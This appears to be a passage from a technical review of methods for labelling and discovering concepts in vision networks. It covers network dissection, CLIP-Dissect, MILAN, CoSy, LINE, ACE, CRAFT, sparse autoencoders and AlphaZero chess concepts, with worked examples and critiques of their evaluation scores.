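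The photographs in the Pascal and ADE datasets differ a great deal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE images. Pascal's bedroom photographs usually show a person or an animal lying on a bed, while ADE's show the whole room. When the researchers used the concepts in each dataset to predict the network's answers, the leading concepts for hockey arenas were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE, but plaything and road with Pascal.

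Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training images, but they admit this is difficult because few large datasets have concept labels. To measure the mismatch between probe and training images, they reset the network's final layer and retrained it to imitate the original network's answers on the probe images. The retrained network agreed with the original on 75.7% of the ADE images and 63.7% of the Pascal images. An explanation that uses only labelled concepts is unlikely to do better, because it has less information than the network's own features provide.

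### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining the class "bathroom" by the concepts "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and the shower and then infers the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such an explanation makes sense only if the concepts are easier to learn than the class. To test this, they trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the features of an ImageNet network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above images without it, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept is.

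The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five most important concepts in its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For each of the ten scene classes the researchers looked at, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself.

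The comparison favours the classes because the scene network had learned them from more than a million photographs, whereas some concepts had little more than ten examples and only a linear classifier to learn them. A network can also combine several unreliable signs into a reliable decision, much as a person can recognise a bathroom in a blurred photograph without being sure of any object in it. The results are a good reason to doubt that a network detects screen doors accurately, but a weak signal for screen doors could still affect its decision.

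### How many concepts people can use

Longer lists also make explanations more work to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 Mechanical Turk workers and showed some of them explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts. These workers marked which concepts appeared in a photograph, and the explanation turned their marks into a score for each of four possible classes.

| Concepts in the explanation | Concepts in the image that workers found | Median time per image | Agreement with the network's answer |
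|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

Other workers saw ten example images for each class and no concepts. They chose the network's answer 60.0% of the time and took 11.6 seconds per image. Results varied so widely between workers that the small advantage of seeing concepts may mean little. When the researchers asked about the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, 82% of the workers preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64.

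Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit is sensible for an explanation that someone has to read, but the list a computer searches can be longer, because a program can compare a unit with thousands of entries and show only the best few. The workers in their study also had little experience of machine learning, and the researchers note that developers looking for faults may accept more complexity.

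### What a closed list is still good for

A closed list has the advantage of testing every network against the same concepts, which is why Bau and colleagues call the IoU "comparable across networks". The claim is more convincing when the networks were trained on the same images, because the list is then less likely to suit one of them better. It is even more convincing for the rotation test, which compared a layer with a rotated copy of itself. The copy had 80% fewer unique detectors. Concepts missing from the list can't easily explain this drop, since both versions contained the same information and were tested against the same list.

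A fixed list also makes it possible to count mistakes. Oikarinen and Weng calculated the share of exactly correct labels for methods that chose from a list containing the right answer, but not for a method that writes free descriptions, because its wording would rarely match the class name exactly.

Even methods that accept any concept rely on fixed lists for their tests. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) criticise earlier methods for needing finely labelled images, and use an image-text model to locate concepts without them. They compare their results with the outlines in Broden to check whether the method finds the right regions. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* also includes a comparison on human-labelled images. Such tests can show that a method works on the listed concepts, but its accuracy on other concepts remains unknown.

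A short list may be enough when someone already knows what problem to look for. An auditor who wants to know whether a skin-cancer classifier reacts to rulers in the photographs needs only one entry. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with captions, two concepts were enough because the researchers knew that the network could only be using the picture, the caption or both.

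## Labelling units with open vocabularies and language models

Most of Broden's 1,197 concepts depend on outlines that people drew by hand, and extending the list would require more outlining. Models trained on pictures and text can replace much of this work because they can score how well a picture fits a word without needing outlines. Since 2022, researchers have used such models to compare units with far longer lists of concepts, and later to generate the labels.

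### A captioner trained on people's descriptions

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, automated the kind of free-form description that Mechanical Turk workers had written for Zhou and colleagues in 2014. Their method, MILAN, uses a captioning model trained on more than 50,000 human descriptions. According to *DeViL* (2023), which reused these descriptions, the MILAN researchers took the 15 images that most activated each unit in networks such as AlexNet and ResNet, masked everything outside the active regions, and had people describe what was left.

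A captioner that always picks the most probable phrase will tend towards phrases like "an object", which fit almost anything. MILAN corrects for this with a rule that *MAMI* (2024) writes as:

label = the description d with the highest value of log p(d | E) − log p(d)

E is the unit's set of masked images, p(d | E) is the probability of a description d given those images, and p(d) is its probability without them. Suppose "an object" has a probability of 0.10 for these images and 0.08 in general, while "vertical rails" has a probability of 0.02 for these images and 0.0005 in general. The differences of the natural logarithms are 0.22 and 3.69, so MILAN chooses "vertical rails", although "an object" is five times as probable for these images.

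This removes the fixed list, so MILAN could in principle have named the unit for rails that Mu and Andreas found. But it is trained to match what people wrote about 15 images per unit. *DeViL* scored captions by how similar they were in meaning to human ones, and MILAN got 0.362, slightly below two other captioners at 0.381 and 0.382. These scores don't show whether a description fits the unit's behaviour on other images.

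### Scoring a unit against 20,000 words

Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, named more output units correctly than network dissection did, without needing outlines or human descriptions of units. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers. The product of an image's list and a text's list is large when the text fits the image.

The method has three steps. The computer first calculates this product for every probe image and every word on a list, which gives a table P with one row per image and one column per word. It then runs the same images through the network under study and records the unit's average activation over each map. Finally, it compares the unit's activations with each column of P and picks the word whose column is most similar:

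label of unit k = the word tₘ with the highest sim(tₘ, qₖ; P)

Here qₖ is the list of the unit's average activations, one per image. The numbers below are invented, and the last row uses correlation as the measure of similarity:

| Probe image | Unit's activation | "stripes" | "zebra" | "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 6 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Striped shirt | 5 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Horse | 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
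| Lawn | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Correlation with the unit | | 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.70 |

"Zebra" fits the top image best, but "stripes" matches the unit's activation across all four images. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) lists the method's usual measure as a softened version of the one in MILAN.

The probe images can be any photographs, and the usual list is the 20,000 most common English words, about 17 times as long as Broden's. But the method averages over the activation map, which discards where the unit was active, so a unit for saddles and a unit for horses could get the same label if the two always appear together. The method also has no equivalent of network dissection's 0.04 cut-off. Some word always has the highest similarity, so every unit gets a label, including those that network dissection would leave unlabelled.

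### Testing a label by drawing it

Nobody can look up the right answer for a free description of a hidden unit. Kopf and colleagues therefore test whether pictures of the label activate the unit. Their procedure, CoSy, feeds the label to an image generator, runs the generated pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and compares the unit's activations on the two sets. It reports two scores:

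AUC = share of all pairs (one generated picture, one control photograph) in which the generated picture activates the unit more

MAD = (average activation on generated pictures − average on control photographs) ÷ standard deviation on control photographs

An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. To check the procedure, Kopf and colleagues applied it to output units, whose correct labels are known. In four networks the correct labels had AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. They then tested three labelling methods on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. The third method, INVERT, has an advantage on AUC because it chooses among the labels of an annotated dataset by maximising AUC.

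| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (a self-supervised transformer), ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

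MILAN did little better than chance. Kopf and colleagues point out that it often produces phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing", which an image generator can't draw well. A low score can therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that the generated images depict it badly, so "white areas" might describe a unit accurately and still score low.

### Which scores can detect a bad label

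Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether the scores fall when a correct label becomes too narrow or too broad, as a useful score should. They simulated a label that is too narrow by deleting a random half of a concept's marks, and one that is too broad by adding as many false marks as there were true ones. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in both tests.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on the 10 dog pictures in a set of 10,000 images, and 0 on the rest:

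| Score | Label covers all 10 dogs | Label covers 5 dogs | Label covers 10 dogs and 10 other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Detection accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Difference in average activation | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Activation coverage, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall, does not change when a label is too broad, and detection accuracy, or precision, does not change when it is too narrow. The difference in averages hardly changes with a narrow label when the concept is rare, because five overlooked dogs have little effect on an average that includes 9,990 other images.

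The five scores that passed were IoU, the F1 score (which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU), correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. IoU fell for 93.6% of the units in the first test and 99.8% in the second. Plain accuracy and rank correlation failed both tests. MILAN's type of measure passed with some settings and failed with others.

Asking people whether a phrase fits a unit's top images measures only activation coverage, which never fell in the second test. The approval ratings that Mechanical Turk workers gave to network dissection's labels therefore can't reveal labels that are too general. Both of CoSy's scores failed the first test because they rely on generated pictures. AUC fell for 53% of units and MAD for 60%. If a unit responds to all dogs but its label is "poodle", the generator draws only poodles and none of the other dogs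 that the label leaves out, so the unit responds to every picture and the score is excellent.

Passing is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with known labels to measure how consistently each score ranked right labels above wrong ones. The correlation score reached 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU. They suggest that IoU loses information by reducing activations to "active" and "inactive". Any score also depends on correct information about which images contain the concept, whether it comes from people or from another model.

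### Outlines for any word

Mu and Andreas's formulas, which join listed concepts with AND, OR and NOT, still required outlines of those concepts in the probe images. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin get the outlines from a segmentation model that accepts any words the user types. For each set of words, the model assigns every pixel of every probe image to the word that fits it best. The computer then searches for the formula with the highest IoU, as before. A user can supply several sets, such as bird species and body parts, so that a pixel can be both "sparrow" and "wing".

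To find out what the change costs, La Rosa and Gilpin used the ADE photographs, which people had already outlined, and gave the segmentation model the same list of concepts. They examined 512 units of an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places, with formulas of up to three concepts for each of five activation ranges:

| Activation range | IoU with human outlines | IoU with model-made outlines | Concepts in common |
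|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The 0.130 in the third range may be a copying error, because all three of the paper's scores for model-made outlines in that range are identical to those in the second. Otherwise the two columns are close, and La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that explanations do not get noticeably worse.

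The last column weakens that conclusion. At the strongest activations, which matter most for labelling, the two sets of outlines led to different concepts almost half the time. Some differences are harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others come from mistakes, as when the segmentation model labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. IoU can't reveal such a mistake because it is calculated from the same faulty outlines, so a unit that detects tanks would score well with the label "arcade machine".

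The method is more useful where no human outlines exist. La Rosa and Gilpin applied it to a 50-layer ResNet trained only to distinguish bird species. With bird photographs, the average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.077. Using ADE's photographs and human outlines instead gave an average of 0.052 and labels such as "pool table" and "car". A hundred people rated how relevant the concepts were to the task on a scale from 1 to 5, and the open-vocabulary concepts averaged 4.30, compared with 1.51 for the ADE concepts.

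The user still has to supply the word list. One unit in the scene network appeared to respond to shop windows, but ADE has no such label, so the search returned "trade name" with an IoU of 0.093. The researchers noticed the shop windows by looking at the pictures themselves, then added the missing words. The new formula included those words and had a higher IoU.

### A language model that revises its own labels

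*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) automates this step too. It starts with the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, scored by how strongly photographs of each class activate the unit, and keeps the five best names and five random ones. A language model receives these ten names with their scores and generates a new candidate. An image generator draws five pictures of the candidate, and the method records the unit's average activation and adds the candidate to the list with its score. After ten rounds, the language model writes one more label summarising the top three, and the method selects the label with the highest score.

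For one unit in a 50-layer ResNet trained on Places, the best starting names were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model then proposed "flat surface", which scored only 0.11, and "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, the highest of any candidate. Later candidates included "iron" (0.23) and "weighted axis" (0.16). Three of the ten rounds repeated names from the starting ten. Because the search kept to names related to weightlifting after that, it did not test whether the unit responds to pool tables for a separate reason.

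In LINE, the language model wrote the winning label for 25% of units on average, and for 44% in the network with the highest share. Zaigrajew and colleagues calculated these shares from 100 units in each of six networks. The paper's abstract describes the result as LINE discovering on average 25% of new concepts missed by predefined vocabularies, but the figure is a share of units, not of the concepts in a network, and it doesn't estimate how many concepts lie outside human lists.

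The "predefined vocabulary" in this comparison was also a weak baseline. It consisted of ten names taken from ImageNet's classes, without Broden's concepts or CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words. A longer list might well have included a word as common as "weightlifting". The language model's share rose to as much as 58% when the researchers cut the starting pool from 1,000 names to 100, so the figure depends heavily on the length of the starting list.

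A label can also win narrowly, since each score is an average over five pictures. Comparing LINE with a version that keeps the best of the ten starting names shows what the new labels add. LINE had the higher average AUC on CoSy, 0.95 against 0.90. But CoSy can give high scores to labels that are too narrow, and both CoSy and LINE's search reward strong activation on generated pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation, over a set of real photographs, between a unit's activations and an image-text model's scores for its label. This type of score passes both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. The average correlation was 0.047 for LINE and 0.045 for the starting names, and the starting names did better in three of the six networks.

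So the language model often finds a phrase that activates the unit more strongly, but there is little sign that the phrase describes the unit's whole range better. Joining each unit's three best labels raised the correlation to 0.072, a much larger gain. This fits the evidence that many units respond to more than one thing.

### Near misses as evidence

A unit's top images can mislead any labelling method if they share something incidental. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction found by a sparse autoencoder. Nearly all its top images showed spiders, and several methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". But the direction responded to the webs, and pictures of spiders did not activate it strongly.

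To separate the two, Bouanani and colleagues pair each top image with a near miss, the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. They use the pairs twice. First, a model that accepts both images and text sees the two groups side by side and generates concepts that are present in the first and absent from the second. Then a CLIP-like model chooses among the candidate labels, after subtracting from each top image what it shares with its near miss:

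v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) are the lists of numbers for the top image and the near miss, each scaled to length 1. The angle brackets stand for the product of the two lists, and γ sets how much to subtract, from 0 to 1. Suppose the first number measures "spider" and the second "web". A top image with both might be (0.8, 0.6), and a near miss with a spider but no web (1, 0). Without subtraction, "spider" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. The product of the two lists is 0.8, so full subtraction leaves (0, 0.6), and "web" wins. With γ = 0.5 the result is (0.4, 0.6), and "web" still wins.

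The near misses made the generated labels more varied. Of 600 labels for 200 sparse-autoencoder directions, 529 were distinct, compared with 390 when the model saw only top images. Bouanani and colleagues also measured the average activation on generated pictures of the label, as a percentage of the highest activation on any probe image. For a 50-layer ResNet, CLIP-Dissect reached 31.1% and the subtraction method 34.4% with the same list of class names. Adding the contrastive labels to the list raised the subtraction method's score to 41.2%. Being too narrow hardly lowers a label's score on this measure, as with CoSy. An older method that fits labels to the unit's whole range of activations did better on correlation over real photographs, averaging 28.3% against 25.7%.

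Subtraction can remove too much. For a direction that responds to elephants, the near misses were other animals in similar surroundings. Full subtraction removed most of what marks an elephant as an animal, and the method labelled the direction "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it gave the label "African elephant". In a test on skin photographs, the top images and near misses were very alike, with an average similarity of 0.96. As a result, full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect, while half subtraction (γ = 0.5) did best once the contrastive labels were available. How to choose γ in advance remains unsolved.

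### How open an open vocabulary is

Even with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the choice of words affects the result. Kopf and colleagues added each dataset's class names to CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary. Zaigrajew and colleagues left them out, and the method's AUC for a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet was 0.87, compared with 0.95 in the earlier study. They tested a different sample of units, so part of the gap may be due to chance, but they attribute the earlier, higher scores to the added names.

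Generated labels are limited by the models used to produce them, rather than by a fixed list of concepts. CLIP learned from captions, so it is best at distinguishing things that people mention in captions. For the skin photographs, Bouanani and colleagues had to switch to a more capable model because the first ones produced generic, non-medical labels. They note that their method also has CLIP's blind spots, because it uses CLIP to measure how similar images are. If CLIP can't distinguish two textures, it can't supply the near miss that would show that a unit prefers one of them.

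The images also limit the labels. CLIP-Dissect and the formulas can only describe what a unit does on the probe images, so they can't produce "shop window" if none of those images shows a shop, whatever the vocabulary. LINE can generate new pictures, but only of things its language model suggests and its generator can depict. It labelled one unit "graduation attire", although its pictures activated the unit less than those from a rival method. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to starting names unrelated to the feature and to the difficulty of describing the feature at all. Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable generator for the skin photographs, so they couldn't test their labels on new pictures.

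LINE, like CLIP-Dissect, names every unit, so nearest-label errors also remain possible. They may be harder to notice, because a fluent phrase looks more deliberate than "cradle" for a set of rails. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, warn that choosing a name by CLIP similarity takes little compute but tends to miss a concept's exact boundaries. They recommend automated agents that edit images to check, for instance, whether a unit responds to colour or shape, followed by human review of the names. These checks are practical for a few dozen units but hardly for thousands.

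Finally, the methods must express each label as a phrase, usually a short one. LINE prompts its language model for one to three words, and Bouanani and colleagues allow up to four. "Spider web" fits, but a description of a particular curve at a particular angle against a lighter background does not. Longer descriptions would help only with patterns that people can put into words. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, people could often predict which image would activate a unit without having to name what they had recognised, and a labelling method cannot report that kind of knowledge.

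## Finding features first and naming them afterwards

Labelling methods start with a unit and search for words that fit it. Other methods first extract recurring patterns from a network's activations, then have people or a language model name the patterns. The extraction needs no list of concepts, so it can find a pattern that nobody has a word for.

The simplest way to find features before naming them is to look at the units one by one. Researchers who did this with InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, found units that respond to curves at a particular angle. They also found high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as at the outline of a furry animal against a blurred background. Broden has no entry for either feature, so network dissection could not label these units correctly. A researcher can test whether a unit detects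 curves without labelled photographs, by drawing curves at different angles and recording the unit's response.

Inspecting single units works only if they are readable. *ESSI* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, calls the readable filters in Inception's early layers a lucky exception, because one unit usually responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Most later methods therefore look for groups of similar activations or for directions in activation space.

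### ACE: clustering pieces of photographs

With concept activation vectors, people have to think of a concept before they can test it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced ACE to remove that step (*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, 2019). They applied it to Inception v3, using 50 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes.

ACE cuts each photograph into segments three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that whole objects, parts and textures can each fill a segment. This gives 7,250 overlapping segments per class. ACE resizes each segment, pads it with grey and runs it through the network, then sorts the segments into 25 clusters by their activations in a late layer. It keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, which is at most 1,000 of the 7,250 (14%), and discards clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs. It then uses each remaining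 cluster as the set of concept images for a TCAV score.

Some results would have been hard to guess. For basketball, the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers looked at 50 of the training photographs for that class, and 48 included a jersey.

Thirty people took part in two tests of the clusters. In the first, they had to find the one image out of six that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with concepts from Broden. In the second, they described a cluster in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People agreed much more about which pictures belong together than about what to call them. The least typical segments had already been removed from ACE's clusters, so the 99% does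 not show how coherent those segments were.

The network's classifications also depended on these clusters. Removing the five most important concepts from photographs made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues then pasted segments from a class's top four concepts onto a blank image at random positions. For 20 of the classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these images, which suggests that it uses the pieces of those objects but doesn't require them to be in the right arrangement.

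ACE can return what looks like the same concept several times. It found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts, and the researchers could not tell whether the network represents them differently or the clustering had split one concept. A few clusters made no sense to people, but none of these were among the five most important concepts for a class. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE finds only concepts that exist as groups of pixels.

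*ConEx* criticises ACE for using generic segments that can mix several features, and returns to naming concepts before finding them. It generates a list of textual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and uses a segmentation model to locate them in the photographs. The concepts therefore come with names, but the method cannot find a pattern missing from the generated list.

### The completeness score

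Ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still explain only a small part of what a network does. To measure how much a set of concepts leaves out, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score:

η = (A_concepts − A_random) ÷ (A_network − A_random)

A_network is the network's ordinary accuracy, A_random is the accuracy of guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy the network can reach using concept scores alone. To find A_concepts, the computer replaces a layer's activations with scores for how closely each part of the image matches each concept. A small added network learns to turn these scores back into activations, which the remaining layers of the original network use to classify the image. Suppose a network with 50 classes is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 2% of the time, and using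 the concept scores alone gives 70% accuracy. The completeness is then (70 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 0.77.

Completeness can differ sharply from the share of concepts found. Yeh and colleagues give an example that works with any number of concepts. With three, each concept is present in half the images, independently of the others, and the network answers "yes" if an odd number are present. Someone who knows about only two of the concepts can do no better than guess, so completeness is 0, although two thirds of the concepts are known. Adding the third raises it to 1. A TCAV score might miss all three, because no concept pushes the answer consistently in one direction.

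Yeh and colleagues also used the completeness score to search for concepts. Their method adjusts a set of directions to maximize completeness, while rewarding directions that lie close to many image patches and far from each other. They tested it on artificial pictures containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the correct labels. People who looked at the patches nearest each direction identified all five shapes, compared with an average of three for ACE.

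They then applied the method to an Inception v3 network that recognises 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, and found 53 distinct directions. One responded to the oval heads and large, round, black eyes of rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Another responded to the more rectangular heads of bobcats, lions and gorillas. A concept list with the single entry "head" would not distinguish these two directions.

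Yeh and colleagues point out that a set of concepts could have a high completeness score but still be incoherent to people, which might mean that the network relies on things that are hard to explain. A score is also informative only together with the number of concepts it took to reach it. If there are as many directions as units, even random directions preserve nearly all the information in the layer, except for weak matches, which the method sets to zero.

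Completeness also does not show that the network uses the concepts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, for one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no network, the main term of the score depends only on how well the concept predicts the answer. The score therefore has the same weakness as the percentages for lists, where "sky" can predict "outdoors" even if the network does not use it.

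### CRAFT: splitting activations into parts

ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster, even if it shows both a wheel and a police logo. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, instead treat each piece of an image as a mixture of concepts. Their method takes crops from all the images that a network assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong, and factorises the activations:

A ≈ UWᵀ, with every number in U and W zero or more

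Each row of A holds the activations for one crop. Each column of W is a direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each direction in one crop. The computer chooses U and W to make the squared difference between A and UWᵀ as small as possible. In a layer with two units, the directions might be (2, 0) for wheels and (1, 3) for logos. A crop with activations (4, 6) then contains one part wheel and two parts logo, because 1 × (2, 0) + 2 × (1, 3) = (4, 6).

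The same activations can have more than one exact factorisation. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would also rebuild this crop, as 4 parts of the first and 6 of the second, and would rebuild any other mixture of wheels and logos too, but an analyst would see different concepts in them. Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation is generally not unique. The search for it also reaches only a local optimum, so the result can depend on where the search starts.

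When people can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. The idea is that later layers merge concepts that earlier layers keep separate. In a test, volunteers saw five crops from one class and tried to pick the one that came from a different concept. Non-experts were right 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the finer ones from the earlier layer. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

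A more practical test measured whether explanations help people predict a network's answers for new images. The table gives average accuracy over three sessions. Grad-CAM highlights the important areas of an image without identifying what they show.

| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 62% | 82% | 71% | 94% |
| Kinds of leaf | 75% | 83% | 79% | 86% |
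| Red fox or kit fox | 60% | 54% | 47% | 52% |

Coherent concepts don't always improve people's predictions. CRAFT helped a great deal when the network had a bias to discover, but in the fox task, which the benchmark includes as a case of complex failures, people did worse with either set of concepts than with no explanation.

CRAFT can add to what a highlighted area of an image shows. For example, when a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, CRAFT traced the answer to two concepts common in photographs of shovels: dirt, and the ski trousers of people clearing snow.

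### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

CRAFT looks for a small number of directions per class. A sparse autoencoder looks for many more directions than the layer has units, across all classes at once. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write the objective as:

minimise Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z), where z = g(Wᵀx + b) and z ≥ 0

Here x is the list of activations for one image or part of an image, each column of D is a direction in the dictionary, and z lists how active each direction is. The first term is the error in rebuilding x from the active directions. R(z) is usually the sum of the entries in z, so the second term penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Neither term uses labels or words. W, b and the function g calculate z from x. Common choices of g are ReLU and TopK, which keeps only the largest few values.

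Much of the recent work examines vision transformers, which divide a photograph into patches and compute a list of activations for each. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 has 768 activations per patch, and their autoencoder's dictionary has 32,000 directions, about 42 times as many. Using 8 directions per patch, the autoencoder reproduced more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

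The researchers examined simple classifiers trained on DINOv2's activations to find out what the directions are useful for. For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important directions was what they call an "Elsewhere" direction. In a photograph of a rabbit, it is active on the patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit. If the researchers cover the rabbit, the activity in the background disappears, so the direction can't simply represent grass.

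Network dissection could not label such a direction correctly. Its overlap with "rabbit" is zero, and if most of the rabbits sit on lawns, the best match might well be "grass". Adding words to the list would not help, because the score measures only how much a direction overlaps with the pixels where a concept appears, and this direction depends on an object elsewhere in the image.

Other directions fall outside the usual lists for different reasons:

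- The 50 most important directions for outlining objects all follow contours, such as the edges of ears, towers or the spines of sea urchins. A contour covers very few pixels.
- Many directions useful for judging depth respond to converging lines, to shadows, or to changes between fine and smooth detail. The last group resembles the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.
- Hundreds of directions are active only on DINOv2's registers, which are extra lists of activations that belong to no patch. They respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting and lens distortion, so there is no area to compare with an outline.

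The evidence for these descriptions varies. Fel, Wang and colleagues tested the depth cues by altering the images, for example by blurring away the shadows, and measuring which directions changed. The descriptions of the registers come from looking at examples.

Two other studies found similar directions in DINOv2. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a direction for the edges of flower petals in a dictionary of 16,000, and separate directions for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one dictionary on several models together and found directions active only in DINOv2, including ones for lines running towards a vanishing point and for the tilt of the image.

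### How well descriptions fit the extracted features

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested more systematically what share of a dictionary's features people could describe, which striking examples don't show. They trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three vision models and three collections of photographs, 27 combinations in all, and examined up to 200 features in each.

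For each feature, they divided each of the images that activated it most into a 4 by 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model read the captions and activations for five images and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the activations in five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

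| Type of autoencoder | Variance rebuilt | Average score of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a sparsity penalty | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK, which keeps the largest activations | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which adds one direction at a time | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Every autoencoder rebuilt the activations well, but even in the best combination the average correlation was 0.43, which means the short descriptions explained less than a fifth of the variation in the dictionary entries' activity. A dictionary can therefore capture nearly all the variance in a layer even when short descriptions explain little of what its entries do.

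Part of the shortfall may come from the captions. The language model had no access to the images, and a caption for one square of a grid can omit the detail that activates a feature. People who saw the images still scored lower than the language model on the two features they tried, "branches" (0.51 against 0.66) and "water" (0.63 against 0.88). That comparison involved only 16 people, and both features have easy names, so it shows little about features that are hard to describe.

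Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their score with a measure of whether the images that activate a feature look alike. The two measures did not correlate noticeably across the 27 combinations. The reported share of "interpretable" features could therefore be quite different depending on the measure and the cut-off.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

It is hard to prove that a pattern in a vision network is new to people, since most adults can already recognise everyday things such as rabbits. The test is clearer in chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became stronger than any human player. If it has concepts that grandmasters lack, grandmasters who learn them should play better.

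Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts. They used pairs of examples, one that involves a concept and one that doesn't, and looked for a direction that separates the two. The version published in 2025 describes the search as convex optimisation, a type of problem in which a solution that is the best among its neighbours is also the best overall. The researchers then kept only the concepts that were both new and teachable.

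Four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with the moves AlphaZero chose, and afterwards got better at finding the right moves in similar positions. Nobody had to put the concepts into words. The grandmasters' improvement is the best evidence so far for Kim and colleagues' suggestion that people could learn from a superhuman network.

Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement could come from practice with difficult positions. A comparison with players who studied equally strong moves unrelated to the concept would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of learning the concept. The result also provides little evidence about the concepts that the teachability filter rejected. AlphaZero may have concepts that no grandmaster could learn from examples.

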